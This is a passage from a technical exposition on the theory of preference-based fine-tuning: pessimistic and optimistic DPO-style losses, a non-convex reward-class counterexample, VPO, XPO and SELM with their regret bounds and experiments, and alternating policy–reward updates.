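The comparison policy is "always $s$". The data cover it well, since $s$ makes up half of the reference policy's responses. Both reward models give it the same advantage over the reference policy, so its coverage coefficient $C$ is zero. Theorem 5.3 of Liu and colleagues therefore guarantees that the max-min policy's loss relative to "always $s$" shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

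Only a comparison that involves a gamble at the second prompt can distinguish $r_1$ from $r_2$. Huang and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.06, neither gamble appears in the data. (Their calculation counts one response per comparison, but counting both gives $(1-1/N)^{2N}$, which is still at least 0.0625.) This bound is conservative because gambles at the first prompt don't help distinguish the models. The two models fit equally well in about 37% of datasets, however large $N$ is.

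The SFT term adds the same amount to the losses of $r_1$ and $r_2$ for every $\eta$, so the two models remain tied and the min-max step may return $r_2$. The term depends on the reward model only through the highest KL-penalized advantage that any policy can reach. Swapping $g_1$ and $g_2$ turns $r_1$ into $r_2$ and leaves the reference policy unchanged, so this advantage is the same under both models.

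Let $N=100$ and $\beta=1/\sqrt N=0.1$, as in Theorem 5.3. At the second prompt, the optimal policy for $r_2$ gives $s$ weight $\tfrac12e^{5}\approx74$ and $g_2$ weight $\tfrac1{200}e^{10}\approx110$, so it answers $g_2$ more often than $s$.

| Policy at prompt 2 | $s$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $f$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49% | 0.26 |
| Min-max, if it chooses $r_2$ | 40% | under 0.01% | 60% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
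| Max-min | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.50 |

Averaged over both prompts, the min-max policy loses 0.16 relative to "always $s$", while the max-min policy loses 0.014. The min-max policy is slightly worse than the reference policy that training started from.

More data don't help. With 10,000 comparisons and $\beta=0.01$, the min-max policy puts nearly all its probability on $g_2$ at the second prompt, and its loss rises to 0.25. The chance of a tie is still about 37%. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss is at least 1/16 whenever $\beta\le1/(2\log N)$, and the prescribed $1/\sqrt N$ is below that limit for all $N\ge75$.

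A larger $\beta$ would keep the policy away from the gambles. At $\beta=1/\log N$, the loss at the second prompt is only about $1/\sqrt N$. The first prompt is included because a larger $\beta$ causes a loss there. Its safe response is better than the others by only $\zeta$, and when $\beta\ge1/(2\log N)$, the KL penalty leaves at least a third of the probability on responses worth nothing. The resulting loss is at least $\log2/(16\log N)$, which is 0.009 for 100 comparisons and 0.003 for a million. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of comparisons.

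This second bound is weaker evidence against the single loss than the first. At the first prompt, the optimal policy for the true reward falls short by the same amount, and so does the max-min policy with the same $\beta$. The bound shows that fixing the problem with a strong KL penalty greatly reduces performance, but it has nothing to do with convexity.

### The missing average

The average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ gives $s$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ a reward of 1/2 each at the second prompt. Neither gamble beats the safe response under this averaged reward, so there is no reason to move probability to a response that is rare under the reference policy. The optimal policy for the averaged reward is the max-min policy in the table.

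To see why, suppose a policy chooses one gamble more often than the other. The reward model that scores the other gamble higher then gives the policy the lower value, so the policy can raise its worst-case value by making the two probabilities more equal. Once they are equal, $r_1$, $r_2$ and their average all give the policy the same value, and the best such policy is the one that is optimal for the average.

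The order of optimization matters because the class does not contain this average. In the max-min problem, the policy is chosen first, and a policy that favors $g_2$ is then evaluated under $r_1$. In the min-max problem, the reward model is chosen first. It must be $r_1$ or $r_2$, and in either case the policy can favor the gamble with the higher reward. At the second prompt, the best KL-penalized advantage over the reference policy is 0.18 in the max-min problem and 0.27 in the min-max problem.

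Adding the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the class would close this gap. The average fits the tied data exactly as well as $r_1$ and $r_2$ do and allows a smaller advantage, so the min-max step would choose it. The convex-like condition in the proof of Liu and colleagues ensures this. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, relies on convexity in the same way. It bounds the gap between the two orders of play by averaging the reward models from successive rounds, and it assumes a convex class so that this average stays inside it.

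Non-convex policies are less of a problem. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the order of play doesn't matter for a class of neural-network policies when the adversary chooses rewards from a convex set. But this result doesn't apply to DPO with an SFT term, where a single network defines both the policy and the reward.

### Ties, tiny classes and large networks

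The proof breaks ties between $r_1$ and $r_2$ adversarially, and a coin toss would halve the probability of failure. But the failure can also occur without ties. In about 37% of datasets, exactly one comparison involves a gamble at the second prompt, and in about 38% of those its outcome favours $r_2$, for instance because $g_1$ lost to $s$. Since the SFT term doesn't favour either model, $r_2$ then has strictly lower loss. This case alone occurs in about 14% of datasets. For $N=100$, with $\eta$ from Theorem 5.3 at $\delta=0.05$, the max-min policy would still answer $s$ more than 80% of the time on such data.

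A more serious objection is that reward models used in practice can represent more than two functions, and a richer class might contain something close to the missing average. How close it has to be depends on $N$ and $\beta$. If a model rates $g_2$ above $s$ by $\Delta$, its optimal policy answers $g_2$ more often than $s$ once $\Delta$ exceeds $\beta\log N$. At $\beta=1/\sqrt N$, this threshold is 0.46 for 100 comparisons, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.014 for a million. A rough approximation to the average is therefore enough for a small dataset, but the class has to be closer to convex as the dataset grows.

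Large networks may come close to forming a convex class. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, show that the average of $K$ networks with $p$ parameters each can be written exactly as one network with $Kp$ parameters. They call the space of networks "almost convex" for this reason. A large reward model can thus represent the average of two much smaller ones, so the counterexample no longer applies if $r_1$ and $r_2$ are simple enough for the smaller networks to represent.

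But averaging two networks of the full size takes a network twice as large, which is again outside the class. The theorem of Gidel and colleagues therefore guarantees an approximate equilibrium only against smaller networks, with size on the order of $\epsilon\sqrt p$ for an error of $\epsilon$, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With 7 billion parameters and $\epsilon=0.01$, $\epsilon\sqrt p$ is about 840. The theorem also requires a payoff that is linear in each player's model, but the log-likelihood is not linear in the reward.

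*Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018), however, shows that for a fixed architecture with ReLU or sigmoid units, the set of functions the network can represent is not convex, and it remains non-convex even after one adds every function within any chosen distance of it. This holds at every distance because the functions can be scaled up. If the network cannot represent the average of two functions in the set, multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 in both makes their average 100 times as far from the set. Rewards confined to a fixed range can't be scaled this way, so the theorem does not show how large the gaps are for them.

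When two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ trained with DPO define two implied rewards, the average of those rewards corresponds to the policy proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_1\pi_2}$, normalized over whole responses. Averaging the two models' outputs at each token gives a different policy, because it renormalizes after every token. Even a network large enough to contain both models would therefore not obtain the right policy by averaging their outputs this way.

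The proposition shows that the single loss has no general guarantee, but not that it fails for the networks people train. Whether it does depends on whether those networks can represent a reward model that gives moderate rewards to all the untested responses at once, and whether training can find it.

The loss can also fail for reasons other than nonconvexity. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives an example with three responses. The best one has a reference probability of 58% but appears in only one of the $N$ comparisons, which it loses. For any weight on the SFT term, the loss lowers that response's probability to one third, and the policy loses 0.24. Only one number varies among the policies in this example, so their implied rewards form an interval, which is convex. The loss fails here because the SFT term trains the policy to imitate data in which the best response hardly occurs.

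### Repairs and ways around the problem

Later work on the single loss still assumes a convex reward class. In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) add a length penalty to the loss, along with a noise variable for each comparison to account for corrupted labels. They prove that their loss is equivalent to a min-max problem without assuming convexity, but their bound on the policy's performance assumes that the reward class "is a convex set". They correctly point out that one can define a reward class from any parameterized policy, but such a class is generally not convex, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

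No published work appears to bound or measure the difference between the min-max and max-min policies for neural networks. Measuring it would require the max-min policy, which is hard to compute. Experiments usually compare the loss with DPO instead. Chen and colleagues found that the SFT term alone lowered the length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model from 6.29% to 5.50%, while their full method reached 7.61%. A result like this could come from non-convexity, a poor weight or noise in the evaluation.

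Other methods avoid exchanging the maximum and the minimum. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* keeps the game and updates the policy and the model separately. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model against a best-of-$n$ policy, which can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the policy being sampled from. In the counterexample with $N=100$ and $n=10$, even sampling guided by the wrong model $r_2$ would produce $g_2$ only 5% of the time. This protection comes from the limited search, so it weakens as $n$ grows.

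*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data. To combine them, it corrects for each policy's arbitrary reward shift, takes the lowest probability that any policy gives each response, and rescales the results. If one policy had learned $r_1$ and another $r_2$, the combination would answer $s$ 99% of the time at the second prompt. The combination can represent a compromise that neither policy contains, but nothing ensures that the policies will disagree where the data provide no information. The paper's single-policy guarantee covers only the tabular case, in which every response has its own parameter and the reward class is already convex.

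A single-policy guarantee is possible with the KL penalty. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves one for KL-penalized value, using an explicitly pessimistic algorithm. Huang and colleagues instead add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Their method does not require a convex reward class, and its loss in the counterexample is of order $1/\sqrt N$.

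They also note an asymmetry they find surprising: reversing the sign of the SFT term to encourage exploration gives a loss that has guarantees for general policy classes without any convexity assumption.

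## Reversing the sign to explore when new preferences can be collected

With a fixed dataset, favouring a poorly tested response risks a mistake that no later comparison will correct. If developers can collect new comparisons, they can learn how good the response is by trying it, and avoiding it may be the worse mistake. They then want optimism, which judges a policy by the highest value consistent with the data. Changing one sign in the single loss switches it from pessimism to optimism.

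### Why a greedy learner gets stuck

The idea comes from control engineering. *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains* (Kumar and Becker, 1982) studied systems that move randomly between states, with unknown probabilities that depend on the controller's actions. The obvious method is to estimate the probabilities by maximum likelihood, act optimally as if the estimate were correct, and repeat as data arrive.

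This can get stuck, because the data only describe the actions the controller takes. Let $J(\theta,\pi)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ when the probabilities are $\theta$, and let $J^*(\theta)$ be the highest value any policy can reach. Suppose the estimates settle at $\hat\theta$, with optimal policy $\hat\pi$. The controller has used $\hat\pi$ long enough to predict its results correctly, so

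$$J^*(\hat\theta)=J(\hat\theta,\hat\pi)=J(\theta^*,\hat\pi)\le J^*(\theta^*).$$

The estimate can therefore underestimate the achievable reward but not overestimate it. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as the observation behind the method, which adds an opposing bias towards parameters with a larger optimal reward. *Exploration Through Reward Biasing* (2019) revived the method for multi-armed bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions with unknown rewards.

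*Maximize to Explore* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to general function classes. Its method, MEX, chooses the model with the highest optimal value minus a weighted estimation error, then follows the policy that is optimal for that model. MEX estimates the model and optimizes the policy in one maximization, whereas Kumar and Becker used separate steps. Kumar and Becker proved only that their controller is optimal in the long run, while MEX's total shortfall after $K$ episodes grows like $\sqrt K$ under a condition on how well the class generalizes from past data.

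The weight in MEX stays fixed across episodes, so there is no need to search for the multiplier that matches a given confidence set. *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens* (2025) derives the same objective from a different constrained problem, which maximizes value subject to the Bellman equation (the consistency condition for long-term values). The paper uses this derivation to build VAC, an actor-critic method with near-optimal regret guarantees that trains the value function and the policy on one objective. Both papers assume that the agent observes rewards.

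### One formula with two signs

VPO brings reward bias to comparisons. Let $J(r,\pi)$ be the KL-penalized value, $J^*(r)=\max_\pi J(r,\pi)$, and let every reward model average zero under the calibration policy $\pi_{\rm cal}$, as before. Cen and colleagues fit the reward by solving

$$\min_{r}\;\big\{-\ell(r)-s\,\alpha\,J^*(r)\big\},$$

with $s=-1$ offline and $s=+1$ online. The minus sign lowers the fitted reward's optimal value, and the plus sign raises it. Writing the reward in terms of its optimal policy gives

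$$\min_\pi\;\Big\{N\,\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi)+s\,\alpha\beta\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi_{\rm cal}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

For $s=-1$ the second term is the SFT loss. For $s=+1$ it lowers the probability of the responses that $\pi_{\rm cal}$ produces.

The effect appears in the running example if c wins only two of its four comparisons with b, instead of three, while a still beats b in 70 of 100. The calibration policy always outputs b, the reference policy is uniform, and $\beta=0.1$. The maximum-likelihood advantages over b are 0.85 for a and 0 for c, so the greedy policy outputs c only 0.02% of the time.

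The offline penalty relabelled some of a response's wins as losses, whereas the bonus has the effect of relabelling losses as wins. For a policy that always answers c, it relabels $\alpha$ of c's losses. At $\alpha=1.8$, c's record becomes 3.8 wins out of 4, and its advantage rises to 2.94. The same bonus raises a's advantage only from 0.85 to 0.93, because 1.8 relabelled losses hardly change a record of 100 comparisons. The loss is lowest at "always c", so the next round tests c. If c then loses a comparison with b, the minimum returns to "always a" at the same $\alpha$.

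At $\alpha\ge2$, c has no losses left after relabelling, and only the limits of the reward class stop its reward from rising. The same is true of a response that nobody has compared, for every positive $\alpha$. The optimistic loss then has no minimum if each response has its own unrestricted reward, so the theorems need a bound on the rewards or on the policy's distance from the reference policy. In practice, a small $\alpha$ and a limited number of training steps have to keep these from growing too large.

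### One online round and its regret bound

In round $t$ of online VPO, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates two responses to a new prompt. An annotator marks the better one, and the comparison is added to the dataset. The next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, minimizes the optimistic loss on all comparisons so far.

Cen and colleagues bound the cumulative regret, which is the total shortfall in KL-penalized value over $T$ rounds. The assumptions are those of their offline theorem: linear rewards with $d$ features and weights of length at most $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

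$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big[J^*(r^*)-J(r^*,\pi_t)\big]\;\lesssim\; e^{2B+B/\beta}\sqrt{m\,d\,T},\qquad m=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi_{\rm cal}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)},$$

when $\alpha=e^{-(2B+B/\beta)}\sqrt{T/(m\min\{d\log T,\,T\})}$. Collecting $M$ comparisons per round divides the bound by $\sqrt M$.

The proof splits each round's shortfall into two parts:

$$\big[J^*(r^*)-J^*(r_t)\big]+\big[J(r_t,\pi_t)-J(r^*,\pi_t)\big].$$

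Because $r_t$ minimizes the optimistic loss and $r^*$ is in the class, the first part is at most $(\ell(r_t)-\ell(r^*))/\alpha$. By the Hellinger argument from the section on confidence sets, this bound is strongly negative when $r_t$ is wrong about past comparisons. The second part is the amount by which $r_t$ overestimates the value of its own policy. A linear model can fit all past data well and still be badly wrong about the next policy only roughly $d\log T$ times, because each such error adds information about a poorly known direction.

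The rate in $T$ matches that of bandit methods that observe rewards directly, but the constant is very large. With $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponential factor is $e^{12}$, about 163,000. Even with $m=1$, the bound on the average shortfall takes about $2.6\times10^{10}\,d$ rounds to fall below 1.

The $B/\beta$ in the exponent comes from how VPO samples responses. The analysis requires the fitted reward to be accurate about reward differences between the policy's responses and the calibration policy's, but VPO draws both responses in each comparison from $\pi_t$. After training, $\pi_t$ may produce the calibration policy's responses up to $e^{2B/\beta}$ times less often than the reference policy does. If $\pi_t$ nearly always gives one response, most comparisons pair that response with itself and provide no information.

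### XPO: drawing the second response from the reference policy

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, change the sampling. In their method, XPO, one response comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference policy. The new policy minimizes

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;+\;t\,\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi).$$

This is the optimistic loss with the reference policy as the calibration policy, estimated from the reference responses already in the data. Here $\alpha$ includes the factor $\beta$. Each comparison now measures the current policy against the same baseline as the bonus does. Xie and colleagues report that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the method from exploring at small $\beta$, even when the reference policy has good coverage.

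They also prove that random sampling alone may not explore enough. Online DPO repeats DPO on pairs drawn from the current policy, with no exploration term. For every $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a two-response problem in which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds is at least 1/8 below the best KL-penalized value. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta=0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. The reference policy rarely gives the better response, so online DPO may never see it. The XPO term helps here because there are only two responses, so moving probability away from the common one moves it to the better one.

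XPO's guarantee assumes that the policy class $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy and that $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})|\le V_{\max}/\beta$ for every policy in it. It replaces coverage by the reference policy with coverability,

$$C_{\rm cov}=\inf_\mu\,\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

which asks how well the best possible data distribution $\mu$ could cover all policies in the class. With two responses, $C_{\rm cov}$ is at most 2, however rare one of them is under the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and a suitable $\alpha$, the best of the policies trained over $T$ rounds falls short by at most a constant times

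$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\rm cov}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Nothing here is exponential in $1/\beta$. For rewards in an interval of width 2, as in the VPO calculation above, the factor in front is about 220 if $V_{\max}$ is also 2.

For language models, the size of $C_{\rm cov}$ is an open question. It can be as large as the number of possible responses, and is small only if the policies in the class overlap substantially. The theorem also covers multi-step tasks if each action has a fixed result, as adding a token to a text does.

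### SELM and the role of its bonus

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives almost the same loss from the goal of fitting a reward model that both explains the data and has a high maximum. The method, SELM, splits an existing preference dataset into three parts, one for each round. In each round, the current model writes one new response per prompt. A small ranking model ranks it against the two existing responses, and the best and worst of the three form the training pair. The trained model then becomes the reference policy for the next round.

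Zhang and colleagues bound the cumulative regret by a constant times $\sqrt{d_{\rm P}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\,T\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}$, where $d_{\rm P}$ measures how hard the problem is to explore and is of order $d$ for log-linear policies. They prove this for a variant closer to XPO than to the method they ran. Their $R_{\max}$ bounds $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})|$ with no factor of $\beta$. If true rewards lie in an interval of width 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy can have a log-ratio close to 10, so $e^{R_{\max}}$ can be about 22,000. The bound still contains a factor that can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$.

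They also argue that the bonus steers exploration towards promising responses, whereas DPO favours unseen responses indiscriminately. Their Theorem 5.1 states that the bonus lowers the probability of responses from a policy that minimizes the implied reward, subject to a KL penalty. Working out that policy gives

$$\pi_\rho\,e^{-\hat r_\rho/\beta}=\pi_\rho\cdot\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}}{\pi_\rho}=\pi_{\rm ref},$$

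where $\pi_\rho$ is any policy in the class and $\hat r_\rho$ its implied reward. The theorem therefore restates that the bonus moves probability away from the reference policy. Whether the probability goes to good responses depends on the comparisons and on how the network generalizes from them.

### Experiments with language models

The table gives the length-adjusted win rates against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2.0 for all three methods, in percent, before training and after three rounds.

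| Method | Starting model | Before | Iterative DPO | With optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | Zephyr-7B-SFT | 8.01 | 22.19 | 22.15 |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B-SFT | 8.01 | 22.19 | 24.25 |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 33.17 | 34.67 |
| XPO | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 9.08 | 27.33 | 29.35 |

Most of the improvement comes from collecting new responses, which iterative DPO also does. Optimism adds at most about two points. Xie and colleagues caution that retraining with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points. The first two rows also indicate the noise, because VPO's experiment followed SELM's set-up and reused its DPO results. These two versions of nearly the same method differ by 2.1 points, as much as SELM gains over DPO. VPO did best after its first round, at 22.53%.

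On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO 24.9. XPO solved 76.0% of school mathematics problems, iterative DPO 72.9%, and the starting model 73.5%. Xie and colleagues also tested a model trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, a simple way to obtain varied pairs. It used four times as many generated responses as XPO and reached 31.7% on AlpacaEval but only 23.1 on Arena-Hard.

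Other results fit the theory better. In a simulated bandit with ten responses, VPO had slightly higher regret than greedy maximum likelihood over the first 100 rounds and lower regret later. On a summarization task, its win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's during training but ended higher. In direct comparisons with online DPO, VPO did better with $\alpha=0.1$ than with 0.01. SELM's results also depended on the weight. A very small weight gave almost the same model as DPO, and a large one was less effective.

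These experiments use a few large rounds with AI judges, so they hardly test how regret grows with the number of comparisons. They suggest a small benefit but don't establish its size.

### Optimism needs no convex class

The pessimistic loss solves a min-max problem, which matches the intended max-min problem only under conditions such as a convex reward class. In the optimistic problem both players maximize, and

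$$\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\max_\pi\big\{\ell(r)+\alpha J(r,\pi)\big\}=\max_\pi\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big\{\ell(r)+\alpha J(r,\pi)\big\}$$

for any reward class. The highest value over all pairs does not depend on which member of the pair one chooses first. This is why XPO's guarantee covers general policy classes.

In the offline counterexample with two gambles, the optimistic loss might also choose the wrong reward model $r_2$ and favour the worthless gamble $g_2$. But annotators would then compare $g_2$ with the safe response. The safe response wins 62% of these comparisons under the true model and 38% under $r_2$, so after about 38 of them, the results are typically 100 times as probable under the true model as under $r_2$.

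### Optimism is harder to compute

The optimal value for a fixed reward model is an average of $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, up to terms linear in $r$. This value is convex in $r$, and so is the negative log-likelihood. The pessimistic loss adds the two, so it is convex in $r$. The optimistic loss subtracts one from the other, and a difference of convex functions can have many local minima.

The example where c wins two of its four comparisons already has two local minima at $\alpha=1.8$, "always a" and "always c". The loss is 0.38 lower at "always c", but gradient descent from the maximum-likelihood reward stops at "always a", because the bonus acts on a response in proportion to its current probability, and c starts at 0.02%. Fully minimizing the optimistic objective would lead to testing c, but ordinary training on it would not.

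Xie and colleagues note that the optimism term can make their loss non-convex even for log-linear policies. The loss is convex when $\beta$ is at least on the order of the reward range, but they expect it to become harder to minimize as $\beta$ shrinks. For neural networks, both losses are non-convex in the weights, so the pessimistic loss has the advantage of convexity only in reward space.

With linear rewards and an ellipsoid for the confidence set, the optimistic value of a policy is

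$$\hat\theta\cdot g(\pi)+\omega\,\|g(\pi)\|_{A^{-1}}.$$

Pessimism subtracts the norm, so the function to maximize is concave, while optimism adds it, which makes the function convex and puts its maximum at a corner of the set of policies. With a single prompt, the corners are the individual responses, and we can check them all, but with $n$ prompts and two responses each, there are $2^n$. Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback*, studied optimism for linear rewards, where this maximization is NP-hard in general.

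The maximum cut problem gives a short proof. Take a graph with $n$ nodes and let each node $i$ be a prompt whose two responses have features $e_i$ and $-e_i$, where $e_i$ is 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. A policy's average feature at prompt $i$ is then a number $w_i$ between −1 and 1, and $g(\pi)=w/n$ if the baseline picks at random. Let $\hat\theta=0$, and suppose that earlier data make $A$ such that

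$$w^\top A^{-1}w=\sum_i w_i^2+\sum_{(i,j)}(w_i-w_j)^2,$$

with the last sum over the edges. At a corner, every $w_i$ is 1 or −1, and the right-hand side equals $n$ plus four times the number of edges between the two groups. Finding the most optimistic policy therefore means finding the maximum cut. The pessimistic policy for the same data is simply $w=0$.

Replacing the ellipsoid with a looser set avoids this difficulty. A polytope with $2d$ corners contains the ellipsoid if its corners lie $\sqrt d$ times as far out. Optimism over this polytope requires solving one ordinary planning problem per corner, but the bonus can be up to $\sqrt d$ times as large.

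### Removing the exponential factors

The bounds for VPO, XPO and SELM all grow exponentially with the reward range. Chen and colleagues, who proposed comparing against a periodically improved policy, attribute this to the form of the bonus. In all three methods the bonus favors high reward, but the reward of a response that nearly always wins remains very uncertain. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that avoids this by using preference regret, which measures the shortfall in win probability. Large reward gaps that are hard to tell apart from comparisons correspond to nearly equal win probabilities.

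In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) direct new comparisons at the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. For a finite list of responses, they prove regret of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with a constant that is polynomial in all parameters. Removing the exponential constant raises the exponent only slightly at $\beta=0.1$, to 0.52, but at $\beta=1$ the exponent is 0.67.

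An algorithm that needs fewer comparisons may still need a lot of computation. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies algorithms that can only access the base model by sampling from it, and finds that their computational efficiency depends heavily on how well the base model covers good responses. If a good response has a probability of one in a billion, it takes a billion samples on average to see it once. XPO's theorem does not count this computation, because it assumes that the algorithm can minimize the optimistic loss exactly.

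### When to change the sign

The plus sign is appropriate when annotators will compare the responses it favours and training will use those comparisons before the policy reaches users. If an unchanged reward model labels the responses instead, its labels will repeat its errors rather than correct them.

On a fixed dataset, the plus sign makes overoptimization worse. In the example with c's two wins, it changes the learned policy from "always a" to "always c" if training finds the global minimum. If the true advantages over b are 0.85 for a and −0.5 for c, the policy's true advantage falls by 1.35, and no new comparisons are collected that could correct the error.

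Keeping the minus sign in an online setting wastes the opportunity to learn about untested responses. The SFT term can hold an untested response at its probability under the SFT target. If that probability is one in a million, 100,000 comparisons with both responses drawn from the policy have an 18% chance of including it. In a language model, the probability can change through shared parameters, but the loss does not favor sampling the response.

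The sign can also change during a project. Developers with a budget for several rounds of labelling can use the plus sign to choose which responses to compare. After the last round the dataset is fixed, so they should use the minus sign to train the released policy on all the comparisons they have collected.

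## Solving the game with alternating policy and reward updates

On a fixed dataset, the single loss is reliable only when the reward class is convex. Updating a separate policy and reward model in turn removes the need for convexity, but it requires fitting the reward model many more times.

### The loop

Divide the penalized objective by $\eta$ and write it as

$$F(\pi,r)=A_r(\pi)-\frac{\ell(r)}{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=N\eta.$$

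Training starts from $\pi_1=\pi_{\rm ref}$. Round $t$ has two steps:

$$r_t\in\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}F(\pi_t,r),\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\tau r_t(x,y)}.$$

The first step calls the penalized-likelihood oracle once to find a reward model $r_t$ that fits the comparisons but gives the current policy a low advantage over the baseline. The second step makes responses with a high reward under $r_t$ more likely, and the step size $\tau$ keeps the change small. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm outputs the average policy $\bar\pi=\frac1T\sum_t\pi_t$.

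Multiplying out the updates gives $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_{\rm ref}\exp(\tau\sum_{s\le t}r_s)$. This is the optimal policy for the average of the first $t$ reward models under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta=1/(\tau t)$. That average may lie outside the reward class.

This matters in the counterexample with two gambles, where the class contains only $r_1$ and $r_2$ and both fit the data equally well. At the second prompt, with $N=100$, the reference policy gives the safe response $s$ a probability of 50% and each gamble 0.5%. Suppose the first round uses $r_1$, which makes $g_1$ more likely than $g_2$. Then $r_2$ is less favourable to the policy, so the second round uses $r_2$ and makes the gambles equally likely again. Over the two rounds, $s$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ all gain the same factor $e^\tau$ over the filler response. The policy therefore approaches 98% $s$ and 1% for each gamble, while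 the single loss could put 60% on the worthless gamble.

### Why the average policy approaches the max-min value

The policy updates have regret at most $\mathrm{Reg}_T$ if no fixed policy $\pi$ would have earned much more against the same sequence of reward models:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big[V(\pi;r_t)-V(\pi_t;r_t)\big]\le\mathrm{Reg}_T\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

For any reward model $r$ in the class and any policy $\pi$,

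$$\begin{aligned}
F(\bar\pi,r)=\frac1T\sum_tF(\pi_t,r)&\ge\frac1T\sum_tF(\pi_t,r_t)\\
&\ge\frac1T\sum_tF(\pi,r_t)-\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}\\
&\ge\min_{r'\in\mathcal R}F(\pi,r')-\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}.
\end{aligned}$$

The equality holds because $F$ is linear in the response probabilities. The first inequality holds because $r_t$ is the least favourable model for $\pi_t$, the second by the definition of regret, and the third because every $r_t$ belongs to the class. Taking $r$ to be the least favourable model for $\bar\pi$ and $\pi$ to be the max-min policy shows that $\bar\pi$ comes within $\mathrm{Reg}_T/T$ of the max-min value.

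The class of reward models need not be convex, because the proof never averages two reward models into a third. It uses the sequence $r_1,\dots,r_T$ as a mixture, so a policy's average payoff against the sequence equals its expected payoff against an opponent who picks one of these models uniformly at random. This mixture exists even when the class does not contain the averaged reward.

After $T$ rounds of the exponential update with the best $\tau$, the average regret against a policy $\pi$ is at most $R\sqrt{K(\pi)/(2T)}$, where $R$ is the width of the interval containing the rewards and $K(\pi)$ is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the reference policy. For $R=1$ and $K(\pi)=100$, this bound falls to 0.1 after 5,000 rounds and to 0.01 after 500,000. Adding the average regret to the bound from the section on the likelihood penalty gives a single-policy guarantee for general reward classes.

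The argument depends on three demanding conditions. First, each reward fit must reach a global minimum of $F$. If every fit misses the minimum by $\xi$, the final guarantee gets worse by $\xi$, and running more rounds does not remove this error.

Second, the policy has to move gradually, because averaging does not make up for updates that have large regret. In the running example, a policy that jumps to the best reply each time alternates between a and c, so its average is half a and half c. Over the ellipsoid of radius 2, that average has a guaranteed advantage of $0.975-1.175=-0.20$, compared with 0.43 for the max-min policy.

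Third, the guarantee is for the average policy, which picks one of the $T$ policies at random for each response. Developers must therefore store every checkpoint, because averaging the networks' weights would give a different policy. At least one checkpoint earns as much true reward as the average policy, but developers cannot tell which one without knowing the true reward.

### Cycling and its remedies

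Developers would prefer to update both networks by gradient steps and keep the last policy. Even a very simple game shows what can go wrong. Let $f(x,y)=xy$, where one player chooses $x$ to lower $f$ and the other chooses $y$ to raise it. The solution is $x=y=0$. The RLHF game contains this one: for two responses with probabilities $p_1,p_2$ and rewards $r_1,r_2$,

$$p_1r_1+p_2r_2=\tfrac12(p_1+p_2)(r_1+r_2)+\tfrac12(p_1-p_2)(r_1-r_2),$$

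and the last term is half the product of a number that the policy controls and one that the reward model controls.

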